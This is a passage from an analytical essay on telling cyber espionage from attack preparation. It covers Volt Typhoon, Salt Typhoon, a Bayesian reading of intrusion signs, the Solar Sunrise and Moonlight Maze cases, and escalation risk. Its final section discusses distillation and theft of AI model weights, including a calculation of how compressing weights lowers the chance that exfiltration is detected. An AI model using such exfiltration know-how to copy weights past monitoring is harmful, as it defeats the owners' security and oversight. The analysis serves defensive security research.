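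She said "know", a stronger claim than the agencies' "high confidence", but in the remarks Temple-Raston reports she relied only on the choice of target. That argument is weak because QTFY went after utilities during what officials and reporters treated as an espionage campaign. The agencies' combination of targets, behaviour and stolen material is better evidence.

A clearer definition would not by itself tell a defender whether an intrusion is espionage or attack preparation. The Pentagon's 2010 definition depends on the intruder's purpose, which nobody can see on a machine. A rule about which systems are off limits would be easier to apply. If governments agreed to stay out of one another's water systems, for example, any foreign government found in one would be breaking the rule, whatever its purpose. But states would also have to give up any spying they do there.

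### What investigators found in 2025 and 2026

Dragos, which specialises in protecting operational technology, reported in early 2026 that Volt Typhoon had remained active throughout 2025. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos saw the group shift towards interacting directly with devices connected to operational technology and stealing sensor and operational data. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find".

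SoylentNews, a site that reposts news articles, quotes Lee as saying that nothing the hackers took was useful as intellectual property and that everything they learned was useful only for disruption or destruction. If Dragos has read the stolen material correctly, this is stronger evidence of attack preparation than the choice of target. But spies want more than intellectual property. Sensor readings from a power company near a naval base might interest a military analyst who only wanted to estimate how the base would cope in a war.

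Dragos also found that a separate group, which it calls SYLVANITE, broke into utilities and then handed the access to Volt Typhoon. This makes the early stage of an intrusion harder to interpret, because the people who break in may not plan to use the access themselves. A defender who catches them has little evidence of its purpose except the choice of victim.

In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the American telecoms company Lumen, described Silent Train, a relay network that Volt Typhoon uses to hide its most sensitive work. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) explains that the hackers reached their victims through chains of compromised routers and other devices, and restored some of the routers to their original state after a single session. They also broke into systems that administrators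 use to manage many machines at once, so they did not have to move through a network step by step and left few traces. In several cases they also erased or altered logs.

These methods remove some of the signs on which the 2024 judgement was based. Investigators at the water utility could follow the hackers from server to server and see where they were heading. An intruder who takes over a central management system may never move between servers in this way, and the defender then learns only what the intruder could reach.

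The new findings also make the group look more like a spy than the advisory did. The researchers say it used Silent Train partly to take data out of networks. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting, adds that most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, many of them in Hawaii, California and Texas. Any intelligence service would look for secrets in such places. Lumen nonetheless believes the group was preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Michael Horka, who led the research, cautioned that Silent Train does not show everything the group does, so the mix of targets may be unrepresentative.

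The same victims can be useful for both espionage and attack. Officials told McLaughlin (2026), for the NPR report *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that Volt Typhoon's targets are well suited to gathering intelligence, but that an adversary could also use them to cut off power or block access to ports.

Official descriptions have varied too. In April 2026 CISA and its foreign partners warned that groups such as Volt Typhoon use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). In October a senior CISA official, Chris Butera, again stressed attack preparation. Speaking generally about hackers affiliated with Beijing, he said they embed themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag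 China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. The most likely explanation is that Volt Typhoon both spies and prepares attacks. If so, a defender who identifies the group has learned something about the intruder's probable purpose but has not established the purpose of that particular intrusion.

China denies any involvement in the Volt Typhoon intrusions, The Record reports. The denial is about who carried out the intrusions, so it doesn't help a defender determine their purpose. A government that denies an intrusion cannot also explain what it was for, and even a government that admitted one would find it hard to prove that its aim was harmless.

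Chinese officials make the same kind of accusation against the United States. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said the American case against QTFY lacked evidence. He accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center and pre-positioning the means to disrupt it, and said Washington had never responded to this charge. The centre keeps the country's official time and presumably holds few political secrets, so much of the support for the Chinese accusation comes from the choice of target, as it did for Neuberger's argument.

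### Salt Typhoon

Another group that American officials link to China, Salt Typhoon, broke into several of the largest American telecoms companies, including Verizon and AT&T. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025), a War on the Rocks article, classes Salt Typhoon's intrusions as espionage and Volt Typhoon's as attack preparation. It notes that both groups live off the land, so their techniques do not distinguish the two.

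Lonergan and Poznansky rely on what China gained and when. Salt Typhoon obtained extremely detailed information from the companies' networks. According to press reports they cite, it also gained access to the phones of President-elect Donald Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance. China could use such information at once. Access to a water plant, by contrast, is valuable mainly for what it would allow in a later crisis.

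Salt Typhoon has been compared with the Chinese theft of millions of American federal employees' records, discovered in 2015. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, said of the theft, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". His reaction shows that officials may treat an intrusion differently once they regard it as spying.

The classification also affects policy. Lonergan and Poznansky argue that the United States cannot deter a theft that has already happened, and that it should answer Salt Typhoon with better defence and counterintelligence. Volt Typhoon has not yet carried out the attack Washington fears, so deterrence could still work. They think the main aim should be to deter the war in which China would use Volt Typhoon's access.

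*Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, a 2026 essay by the US Air Force cyber specialist Morales Torres, puts both groups in the same class. He writes of the two campaigns, "These are not espionage operations." The Air Force's Air University published the essay, which was a finalist in a contest on military doctrine. He relies on a Chinese military doctrine known as systems confrontation, which holds that a country wins by paralysing the communications, logistics, energy supply and command that the enemy's forces depend on. American forces depend on civilian phone networks, so he regards an intrusion into those networks as a step towards that paralysis.

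The doctrine gives China a reason to want access to telecoms companies, but so does ordinary spying, and Morales Torres offers no sign from the networks that favours the doctrine as the explanation. He mentions thefts of call records, the content of communications and congressional staff emails, which are what a spy would take. For Salt Typhoon he cites a 2025 CISA advisory with "Global Espionage System" in its title. A later incident fits the same pattern. *Chinese embassy denies FT reports about China's role in cyberattack*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, recounts a Financial Times report that Salt Typhoon was behind an attack on the emails of staff on congressional committees, including those on China, intelligence and the armed forces. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation.

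On the public evidence, Lonergan and Poznansky are right about what Salt Typhoon has been doing. Morales Torres has a better case about what it could do, because an intruder who controls a phone company's equipment may be able to interrupt calls as well as listen to them. That possibility justifies precautions, but it does not show that the intruders were preparing an attack.

### Combining the signs

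Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a sign should change a defender's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. If the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder is preparing an attack and a 90% chance that they are only spying, the odds of attack preparation are 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the intruder is preparing an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if the intruder is spying. Suppose the sign is movement towards operational technology, and defenders would see it in 40% of attack preparations but only 5% of spying intrusions. The ratio is then 8, which raises the odds of attack preparation from 1:9 (10%) to 8:9 (about 47%). The 40% and 5% rates are assumed for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

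A sign that is eight times likelier under attack preparation therefore leaves the defender close to an even chance. The reason is that spying was so much more common to begin with. Out of 1,000 such intrusions, 100 would be attack preparations and 40 of those would show the sign. Of the 900 spies, 45 would show it too. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, known as the prior:

| Assumed prior for attack preparation | Odds before the sign | Odds after a sign with a ratio of 8 | Probability after the sign |
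|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 8 to 99 | about 7% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 8 to 9 | about 47% |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 24 to 7 | about 77% |

So two governments could agree on everything in the logs and still disagree about the intruder's purpose. Morales Torres's argument from Chinese doctrine is best understood as a reason to start with a higher prior. A defender who has already raised the prior because of the doctrine should not count it again as evidence when reading the signs.

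The absence of a sign is also evidence, though much weaker in this example. On the same assumptions, 60% of attack preparations and 95% of spying intrusions would show no movement towards operational technology. The ratio of about 0.63 lowers the probability of attack preparation from 10% to between 6% and 7%, so a defender can be only slightly reassured that an intruder has so far stayed in the office network.

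Further signs multiply the odds again, but only if each adds new information. The intruder might also have taken diagrams of control equipment, a sign with a ratio of 4 on its own. If this sign were independent of the first once the purpose is given, the odds would rise from 8:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 78%. But intruders who move towards the controls often pick up diagrams on the way, whatever their purpose. Among those intruders, the ratio for the diagrams might be only 1.5, which would make the probability about 57%. The same caution applies to counting victims, since ten water companies may have been broken into because they had the same faulty firewall, not because of a plan.

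The ratios are hard to estimate. Investigators can seldom confirm what an intruder wanted, so no reliable record exists of how often known spies and known saboteurs left each sign. Defenders also see only the intrusions they discover, which leaves out the most careful intruders. A ratio estimated at 8 could easily be 3, which would lower the probability from 47% to 25%.

The calculation also assumes that every intruder is either spying or preparing an attack, but not both. Volt Typhoon may be doing both, and other intruders may work for governments that have not decided which to do. To account for these cases, a defender has to treat them as separate possibilities, each with its own prior and its own likelihood of producing the signs.

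## Have governments misread intrusions, and when would that be dangerous?

In the late 1990s, American officials twice feared that intruders in military networks were fighting a cyber war against the United States or preparing for one. The Solar Sunrise intruders turned out to be teenagers who had broken in for fun, and Moonlight Maze was a Russian espionage campaign. Buchanan cites both as evidence that governments misread intrusions. The United States did not use force in either case, so the two cases are more useful for understanding how such a mistake begins than how it might end.

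### Solar Sunrise

On the first Monday of February 1998, analysts at an Air Force monitoring centre in Texas noticed break-ins at about half a dozen networks around the country. They were used to seeing hundreds of suspicious entries a day, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, but these followed a pattern. The intruders appeared to come first from Harvard and then from institutions in Utah and Texas. They exploited a flaw in Solaris, an operating system that many military bases used. Administrators had received a warning in December to repair the flaw, but many ignored it.

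The United States was then preparing for possible military action against Iraq, which had expelled American weapons inspectors in October 1997 and declared three sites off limits in January. By 6 February, Washington was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. The National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified American documents, reports that investigators followed the intruders' trail to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Emirnet was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq.

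The intruders had reached only unclassified systems, but these handled logistics, administration and accounting. That June, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told the Senate that the military depended on the data in these systems to manage its forces and send them abroad. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, John Campbell, the Joint Staff general in charge of information operations, feared that an enemy could delay a deployment by disabling one part of the system.

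From these facts, officials suspected Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, soon warned President Clinton that a real cyber war might have begun, The Irish Times reported. A year later, Hamre told Congress in *Statement of The Honorable John J. Hamre* that the pattern had suggested possible "preparation for a coordinated attack" on the military's information systems.

The suspicion seems to have weakened quickly. Kozaryn's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (1998) quotes Hamre as saying in March 1998, "After about the first week, we became convinced that it was probably hackers." He added that the foreign link had kept officials from being sure. By then the FBI had found the culprits, so he had a reason to say that officials had guessed correctly. But officials were already telling the press in late February that they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the Gulf deployment,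 according to Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998).

The Pentagon formed a crisis team and put staff on 24-hour shifts. Investigators needed a court order to trace the intruders beyond the nearest internet provider, and they sought nine orders as they followed the connections to servers in the Emirates, Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. Meanwhile, they quietly kept the intruders out of new systems, steered them towards ones they had already entered, and gave them worthless files to download. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to a house in Cloverdale, California.

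The FBI arrested two 16-year-old boys. Asked why he had done it, one replied, "It's the power, dude." Ehud Tenebaum, an older hacker in Israel, had guided them. The National Security Archive describes Tenebaum as a teenager too, but Buchanan and Cunningham count three teenagers and a 20-year-old mentor.

The officials were wrong about who the intruders were as much as about what they wanted. Buchanan's dilemma arises when one state mistakes another state's spies for attackers, but no state was involved here, a complication that Nina Kollars raises in her review of his book. The case is better evidence that coincidental timing can make intrusions more alarming. The same break-ins in a quiet month would probably have worried fewer people, and an FBI memo, *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), cites their scale and timing as the reasons for the Pentagon's concern.

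Buchanan and Cunningham write that the discovery did not come during a major crisis and so lacked the time pressure that might have led to the use of force. But Hamre told Congress that the world situation had "significantly increased pressure for a quick response". The outcome may also have been calm because Iraq was far weaker than the United States. American leaders could wait three weeks for an answer because an Iraqi cyber attack might have delayed their forces but would hardly have defeated them.

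### Moonlight Maze

The Moonlight Maze intruders entered computers at the Defense and Energy departments, military contractors and universities, and copied large amounts of data. Buchanan and Cunningham date the campaign to 1998 and 1999. It became public in March 1999, after members of Congress asked about it around the time of a closed hearing. Clark (1999) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed a "major attack" on its networks. Pentagon sources had told ABC News that the trail led to Russia, although someone elsewhere could have been routing the intrusions through Russian machines.

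Hamre's response became the best-known part of the case. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, he warned the congressional intelligence committees in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Newsweek's *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyerwar'* reports that he made the remark to colleagues, though it also says he had briefed congressional committees. He evidently repeated it, since Randle (1999), a Voice of America reporter, counted at least two occasions that year. Richard Clarke, a senior White House security official, called the intrusions "cyberwar reconnaissance".

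Yet the Newsweek article also quotes Pentagon officials who called the campaign "a state-sponsored Russian intelligence effort to get U.S. technology". So at least some officials in Hamre's department had identified it as espionage while he was calling it war. He may have meant the word loosely, because he also spoke of "a day to day, virtual cold war". Buchanan and Cunningham take such remarks as a sign that American leaders saw foreign intelligence collection as a step towards the use of force. That is plausible, but the case is stronger evidence that American leaders were alarmed than that they misjudged what the Russians were doing.

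The government's actions were milder than its language. The Defense Department ordered all its civilian and military employees to change their passwords, which it had never done before. American investigators also hacked back into computers in Russia to learn more, which makes Moonlight Maze an early example of a defensive intrusion. Washington had not protested to Moscow when Newsweek went to press.

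The FBI asked Moscow for help. It sent a team there on 2 April 1999, according to an internal FBI (1999) memo. Another memo, the FBI's *UNSUB (S) ; ARMY RESEARCH LAB* (1999), gives the aim as identifying those responsible so that prosecutors could charge them. Anton Nossik, who edited a Russian online newspaper, told the trade publication FCW that the Russian government had cooperated fully. He argued that the FBI would not have asked for help if it had suspected that government.

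The facts emerged gradually. In September 1999 a Pentagon spokesperson dismissed much of the press coverage as fabrication, distortion and misquotation, and denied that the intruders had obtained military secrets, according to FCW's *Russia hacking stories refuted* (1999). Allen Thomson, a former CIA analyst, told FCW that Russian intelligence would be unlikely to expose itself with such a large operation when it could quietly build up capabilities for a time of greater need. He guessed that somebody angry about the Kosovo war was acting alone. His reasoning was sensible, but Buchanan and Cunningham think his conclusion was wrong.

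Michael Vatis, head of the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, then gave a Senate subcommittee the first public confirmation of the investigation. Chalmers reported that the intrusions seemed to come from the Russian Academy of Sciences and occurred only during Moscow's business hours. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that at the end of October the FBI had still not established whether the academy was responsible.

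Hamre looked back on his remarks in an interview with FRONTLINE, *john hamre* (2003), and explained that the Pentagon had barely been able to monitor its own systems at the time, "so the attacks looked more serious than they turned out to have been". He did not regret them, because the alarm had helped push the department into a serious security plan. His answer suggests that officials may describe espionage as war, even when they understand it fairly well, partly because doing so gets the attention of the people who control budgets.

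### Four paths from discovery to response

In both cases the government had weeks or months to find out what was happening. Buchanan and Cunningham consider what might happen if leaders found an intruder in an important network during a crisis between two great powers. They define escalation as the use of force, through either a cyber attack or conventional weapons. They expect that leaders could not rule out that the intruder was preparing an attack. Whether the leaders escalated would then depend on how serious they thought the threat was and whether they had other reasons to fight or hold back.

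| Path | How leaders judge the threat | Their other reasons | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | Serious | None needed | Force |
| Deliberate escalation | Serious but tolerable | Favour fighting | Force |
| Dismissal of the threat | Not serious, even if the intruder is preparing an attack | None needed | No force |
| Restraint | Serious | Favour peace | No force |

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side does something it does not consider escalatory and the other side takes it as a serious threat. Routine spying on a network might be such an act. But the target might also strike first because it correctly believes the intruder is preparing an attack.

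Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons why leaders who discover an intrusion during a crisis might retaliate. They might fear losing a military advantage, for example if the intruder could switch off a command network that their forces needed. They might take the intrusion as proof of hostile intent, especially as their opponent's behaviour had already helped to cause the crisis. Emotions could also matter. The political scientist Rose McDermott argues that anger makes people more optimistic and readier to take risks, while fear makes them more cautious. A leader surprised and angered by the discovery might therefore retaliate more quickly than a frightened one.

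The last reason is that the people who understand intrusions best may not be present when leaders decide how to respond. A minister who has never dealt with an implant may think it means war has begun, even if a network specialist might see it as a routine nuisance. Senior officials tend to rely on military analogies. Buchanan and Cunningham mention Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defense, who described fairly low-level operations against the Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs".

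In deliberate escalation, leaders could live with the intrusion but use force anyway, perhaps to gain an advantage or to show resolve. Caitlin Talmadge, who has studied earlier military technologies, thinks new weapons are more likely to speed up pressures that come from policy or doctrine than to force leaders into escalation. An outside observer would have trouble telling deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, because a government that wanted to fight would have good reason to claim that the intrusion had left it no choice.

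Leaders who dismiss the threat may believe a cyber attack would do little damage, or that fear of retaliation will deter it. They may even take the intrusion as a hopeful sign that the opponent prefers hacking to open war. Leaders who choose restraint take the threat seriously, but they may think the dispute is not worth a war or that they would lose one. A state with several enemies also has to worry about striking the wrong one. If nobody can prove that the intruder was preparing an attack, moderates may find it easier to argue for waiting.

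### A crisis, and nuclear command networks

Ideally, leaders would trace an intrusion, learn what the intruder wanted, and expel the intruder before making any decisions. In Solar Sunrise, investigators took about three weeks to trace the intrusions to teenagers who were using a known flaw. In a ten-day crisis, leaders would have had to act before the trace was complete.

If defenders found an old intrusion during a crisis, they would also interpret it in light of everything else their opponent was doing. They would already think attack preparation more likely before examining the logs, so the same logs would look more alarming than in calmer times.

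A simple calculation shows how leaders might decide. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the intruder will attack, *L* is what the target would lose by waiting for that attack, and *C* is the cost of using force now. If force would reliably prevent the loss, it looks worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equally when *p* > *C* / *L*

If waiting could do twice as much harm as striking, leaders would need to think an attack more likely than not to justify striking, but if it could do ten times as much, a probability just above 10% would be enough. A time limit adds to the danger because it stops them from gathering evidence that might lower *p*.

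Nuclear command networks carry warnings of an attack and orders to the forces that would answer it. Buchanan and Cunningham report that analysts worry particularly about a state finding an intruder in these networks during a crisis. The intruder might only be checking that the other side was not about to launch, which could even calm the crisis. But the target would have to consider that the same access might be used to block its orders. A weaker power could fear losing the weapons it relied on to stave off defeat. Buchanan and Cunningham note that a state might use force in order to fire a compromised system while it still works, and with nuclear weapons that would be catastrophic.

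However, *C* rises with *L* here, since the target would be starting, or at least risking, a nuclear war to avoid a possible loss. High stakes therefore do not always favour striking first. A state might instead raise its alert level or prepare its weapons, but the other side could misread those steps too. Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals that both countries stay out of each other's nuclear command systems.

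### What American and Chinese officials thought about the risk

Buchanan and Cunningham could not study such a crisis directly in 2020, because the United States had not had one with China or Russia since the three countries acquired cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. They instead examined statements, military texts and procedures for signs that officials knew about the danger and tried to manage it.

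American officials disliked finding intruders, whatever their purpose. After Russian hackers got into Pentagon systems in 2015, the defense secretary, Ash Carter, said it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks". The Obama administration also considered how others might react to American intrusions. Its secret 2012 directive required the president's approval for any cyber operation, whether for spying, defense or attack, that was reasonably likely to have significant consequences, including loss of life or serious retaliation against the United States.

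The Trump administration relaxed these controls in 2018 and gave military commanders more freedom. The Joint Staff general responsible for cyber operations said that under Obama "anyone could stop the process along the way". Vincent Stewart, a former deputy head of US Cyber Command, said that changes in the law had also allowed more attack preparation against "all of our peers and competitors". Cyber Command argued that its operations would not provoke retaliation that crossed the threshold of armed conflict. By then it had years of experience and better means of identifying intruders, but it had not tested that argument in a crisis with a major power.

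There is less evidence from China, and it is older. Chinese military writers recognise that spying resembles attack preparation, but Buchanan and Cunningham found no discussion of the danger that one side might mistake the first for the second in a crisis. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* states that every country conducts cyber reconnaissance and that this is unlikely to trigger a crisis or a war. The book does not reconcile this view with its claim that an intruder can switch from surveillance to attack almost at once.

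Some Chinese scholars have defended the relaxed view. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, argues from data on past incidents that states facing cyber attacks do not inevitably assume the worst. He worries more about mistaken attribution, citing Solar Sunrise. If a government discovered a third party's intrusion by chance during a military operation, he writes, the discovery could become the "fuse for an unintended crisis". Lyu Jinghua, a former PLA colonel, and the US-based analyst Ariel Levite come closer to Buchanan's concern. They warn that one side might mistake the other's intelligence work for an attack or preparations for one.

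China's military reforms of 2015 and 2016 brought the unit believed to be responsible for cyber espionage and the one believed to be responsible for cyber attacks into a single organisation, the Strategic Support Force. Buchanan and Cunningham think this allowed senior leaders to supervise both more closely. But it may also have made intrusions easier to misread. Before the reforms, a foreign analyst who traced an intrusion to the espionage unit would have had some reason to think it was spying.

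The silence in the Chinese texts might mean that Chinese officials had considered the danger and found it small, or that they had overlooked it. Buchanan and Cunningham think the officials more likely overlooked it, partly because Chinese writing on nuclear crises has also tended to neglect inadvertent escalation. But the two are inferring what a secretive military believes from what its scholars left out of books, some of them years old. They conclude that the evidence does not clearly support the claim that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation, but does not show that the risk is a myth either. They add that even a small risk deserves attention because a war between the two countries would be so destructive.

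The American and Chinese governments both seemed fairly untroubled by how their spying might look to each other. The Americans knew about the problem and believed they could manage it, while the Chinese appeared not to have given it much thought. Both could therefore enter a crisis with intruders in each other's networks, expecting little trouble. They also had no emergency channel specifically for cyber incidents.

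### Lindsay, Slayton and Buchanan

Jon Lindsay thinks the danger is smaller than this suggests. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, he notes that states which suffered disruptive attacks or major espionage campaigns had done nothing, imposed sanctions, or responded covertly and with restraint. He thinks both sides often want to avoid escalation and use hacking because it lets them compete without open fighting. He points to the Cold War, when American and Soviet spies constantly intruded on each other and each government learned what the other cared about. The Soviets detected some of the secret collection that the United States used to target their nuclear forces.

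He also argues that spies have good reasons not to become saboteurs. A failed attempt to disrupt a network exposes the methods that made the spying possible, while an intruder who keeps collecting may gather useful intelligence for years. If the target discovers the access, the intruder loses only that access and can try to rebuild it. Lindsay concludes that hacking is so useful for collecting information that its resemblance to attack preparation may not be very dangerous.

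This is a good reason to expect most intruders to keep spying, but it applies best in peacetime. A state that expects a war next week would gain less from years of future intelligence and more from disabling its enemy's communications. The target knows this too, so it has less reason to feel reassured in the situation that worries Buchanan most.

Lindsay's other argument does apply to crises. Buchanan assumes that higher stakes produce urgency and fear, but Lindsay replies that they can also encourage concessions. A state that discovers an intruder throughout its military networks may realise that it would lose a war, and so have an incentive to settle. Near misses can be interpreted either way. Buchanan opens his first chapter with an American U-2 spy plane that flew into Soviet airspace by mistake during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lindsay remarks that the incident might have started a world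 war but did not.

Rebecca Slayton disputes another part of the argument, the belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She agrees that old computers and industrial systems are hard to repair, but argues that networks connected to the internet are much easier to get into than isolated ones in a hostile country. Well-run organisations can also defend themselves more cheaply than badly run ones. She suspects that American officials who stress the attacker's advantage are often asking for more money and authority, and that security companies profit from the same fears.

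Slayton adds that even a real advantage for hackers might make states safer. She cites Erik Gartzke's argument that attacking armies depend more on command networks than defending ones do. If so, hackers who can easily disrupt those networks would make an invasion harder. But she also points out that attackers can lose their access when the target replaces a computer or finds the intrusion. That could tempt them to act early, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

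Buchanan replies to Slayton that he never claimed a general advantage for attackers, and he agrees with her that the balance depends on the two adversaries. He argues that a security dilemma comes from what leaders believe, and that American and Chinese leaders widely believe attackers have the advantage. Slayton accepts that perceptions matter but cautions against taking them at face value. The exchange leaves little disagreement between them, but it changes the remedy, because if the danger comes from a mistaken belief, better information about how difficult attacks are could reduce it.

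In January 2018, Buchanan agreed with Lindsay that no state had ever answered a cyber attack with a physical strike. But he called the evidence mixed because states that suffer espionage often describe it in military terms, citing Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze. Solar Sunrise is the stronger example, since officials briefly feared an Iraqi attack that nobody was planning. Buchanan fears that a government with less restrained leaders will make a similar mistake during a crisis. He and Lindsay agree that governments that understand the problem are less likely to make such mistakes.

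The wider research mostly favours Lindsay. Buchanan and Cunningham reviewed it in 2020 and found that studies of past incidents, surveys and simulations show little connection between cyber attacks and escalation, in peace or in war. American survey respondents were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. In wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American officials and officers, players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they considered them too provocative, and later because they considered conventional weapons more effective. But none of the past incidents came from a crisis between great powers with modern cyber capabilities, and American participants cannot show how Chinese leaders would behave. China's past restraint may also have had little to do with hacking, because China would have faced a much stronger American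 military in any war. Buchanan and Cunningham warn that this American advantage is shrinking.

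## What would a lab be doing if it followed stolen weights into a government network?

No AI company is publicly known to have broken into a government's network to look for a stolen model, so the case is hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Only a few cases were known in the autumn of 2026, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The closest precedent for such a pursuit is the NSA's entry into Chinese hackers' computers.

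If an American AI lab traced a stolen copy of its best model's weights to a foreign ministry or a military network, the lab might want to locate the copy, confirm that the model is its own, watch what the government does with it, or delete it. These actions require different kinds of access and leave different traces.

### Stolen weights and distilled models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers use the models by sending requests to those servers. Someone who copied the weights could run the model on other hardware, where the company could not see or refuse requests.

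A state might want to steal a model's weights for several reasons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a theft could erase years of a rival's technological lead. The thief could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. An intelligence service would probably also value being able to plan a cyberattack with the model's help without revealing the plan to an American company.

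A thief would still need hardware to run the stolen weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on access to AI models, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its Kimi K3 model. Weights also don't explain how a developer trained the model, so a thief who relied on stealing them would have to steal again to keep up.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. A company collects another model's answers to a very large number of requests and trains its own model on them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the technique well established and often legitimate, but a company can also use it against a rival's wishes by opening accounts under false names.

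In September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

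After distillation, a lab has nothing to retrieve, because the other company took only answers from the lab's servers and used them to train a separate model with its own weights. The lab can close the accounts or, as the advisory suggests, give suspected copiers altered answers. If it broke into a foreign network to delete that model, it would be destroying something another company had built, however unfairly. The lab could claim to be pursuing its own property only if someone had stolen its weights.

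### The risk of theft

Labs and research institutes expect capable states to try to steal model weights. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, describes a growing risk of theft by sophisticated adversaries and proposes a data centre design that could resist them. RAND had earlier set out five security levels for AI models. The highest is for systems that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hacking organisations, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND also identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the research.

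Anthropic does not claim to have reached that level. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger at ai.rud.is, summarises the company's own report on the risks of its models. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover governments that combine several previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no other leading developer could currently stop such an attacker either. It also expects stealing weights to become more tempting as labs check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder. The measures in the September advisory could therefore increase the risk of theft.

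Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, says Anthropic hopes to remain highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights but cannot promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. In October 2026 the company said it planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Its IPO filing that month warned investors that states or its own staff might gain unauthorised access to information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

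Outsiders have already entered OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The Indian Express reports that a hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2023, and that in July 2026 researchers from a security firm reached OpenAI's main code repository with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI says the repository does not contain its weights. In October another security firm said it had broken into Anthropic's internal messaging channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models.

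The recent incident most like a theft of weights was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses and was breached twice in October 2026. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the hackers reached some partially created AI models. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks referred more vaguely to "datasets and other AI-related data" and blamed criminals.

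These break-ins show that hackers can get into AI companies, but they are weaker evidence that hackers can steal a complete copy of a leading model. Some thefts may also have gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Alper reports that Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five American companies asking for records of every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' weights.

### How big is a stolen model?

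The size of the weights affects how easily a thief can take them and how easily a lab can find them again. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about 2 terabytes

That would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A thief who has to send it out over a closely watched network has a harder task, because a slow transfer gives defenders time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how far compression could shorten the transfer. They assumed that defenders have the same chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days goes undetected is:

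(1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 1%, for example, a transfer of 160 days goes undetected about 20% of the time. If the thief first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the transfer takes ten days and goes undetected about 90% of the time.

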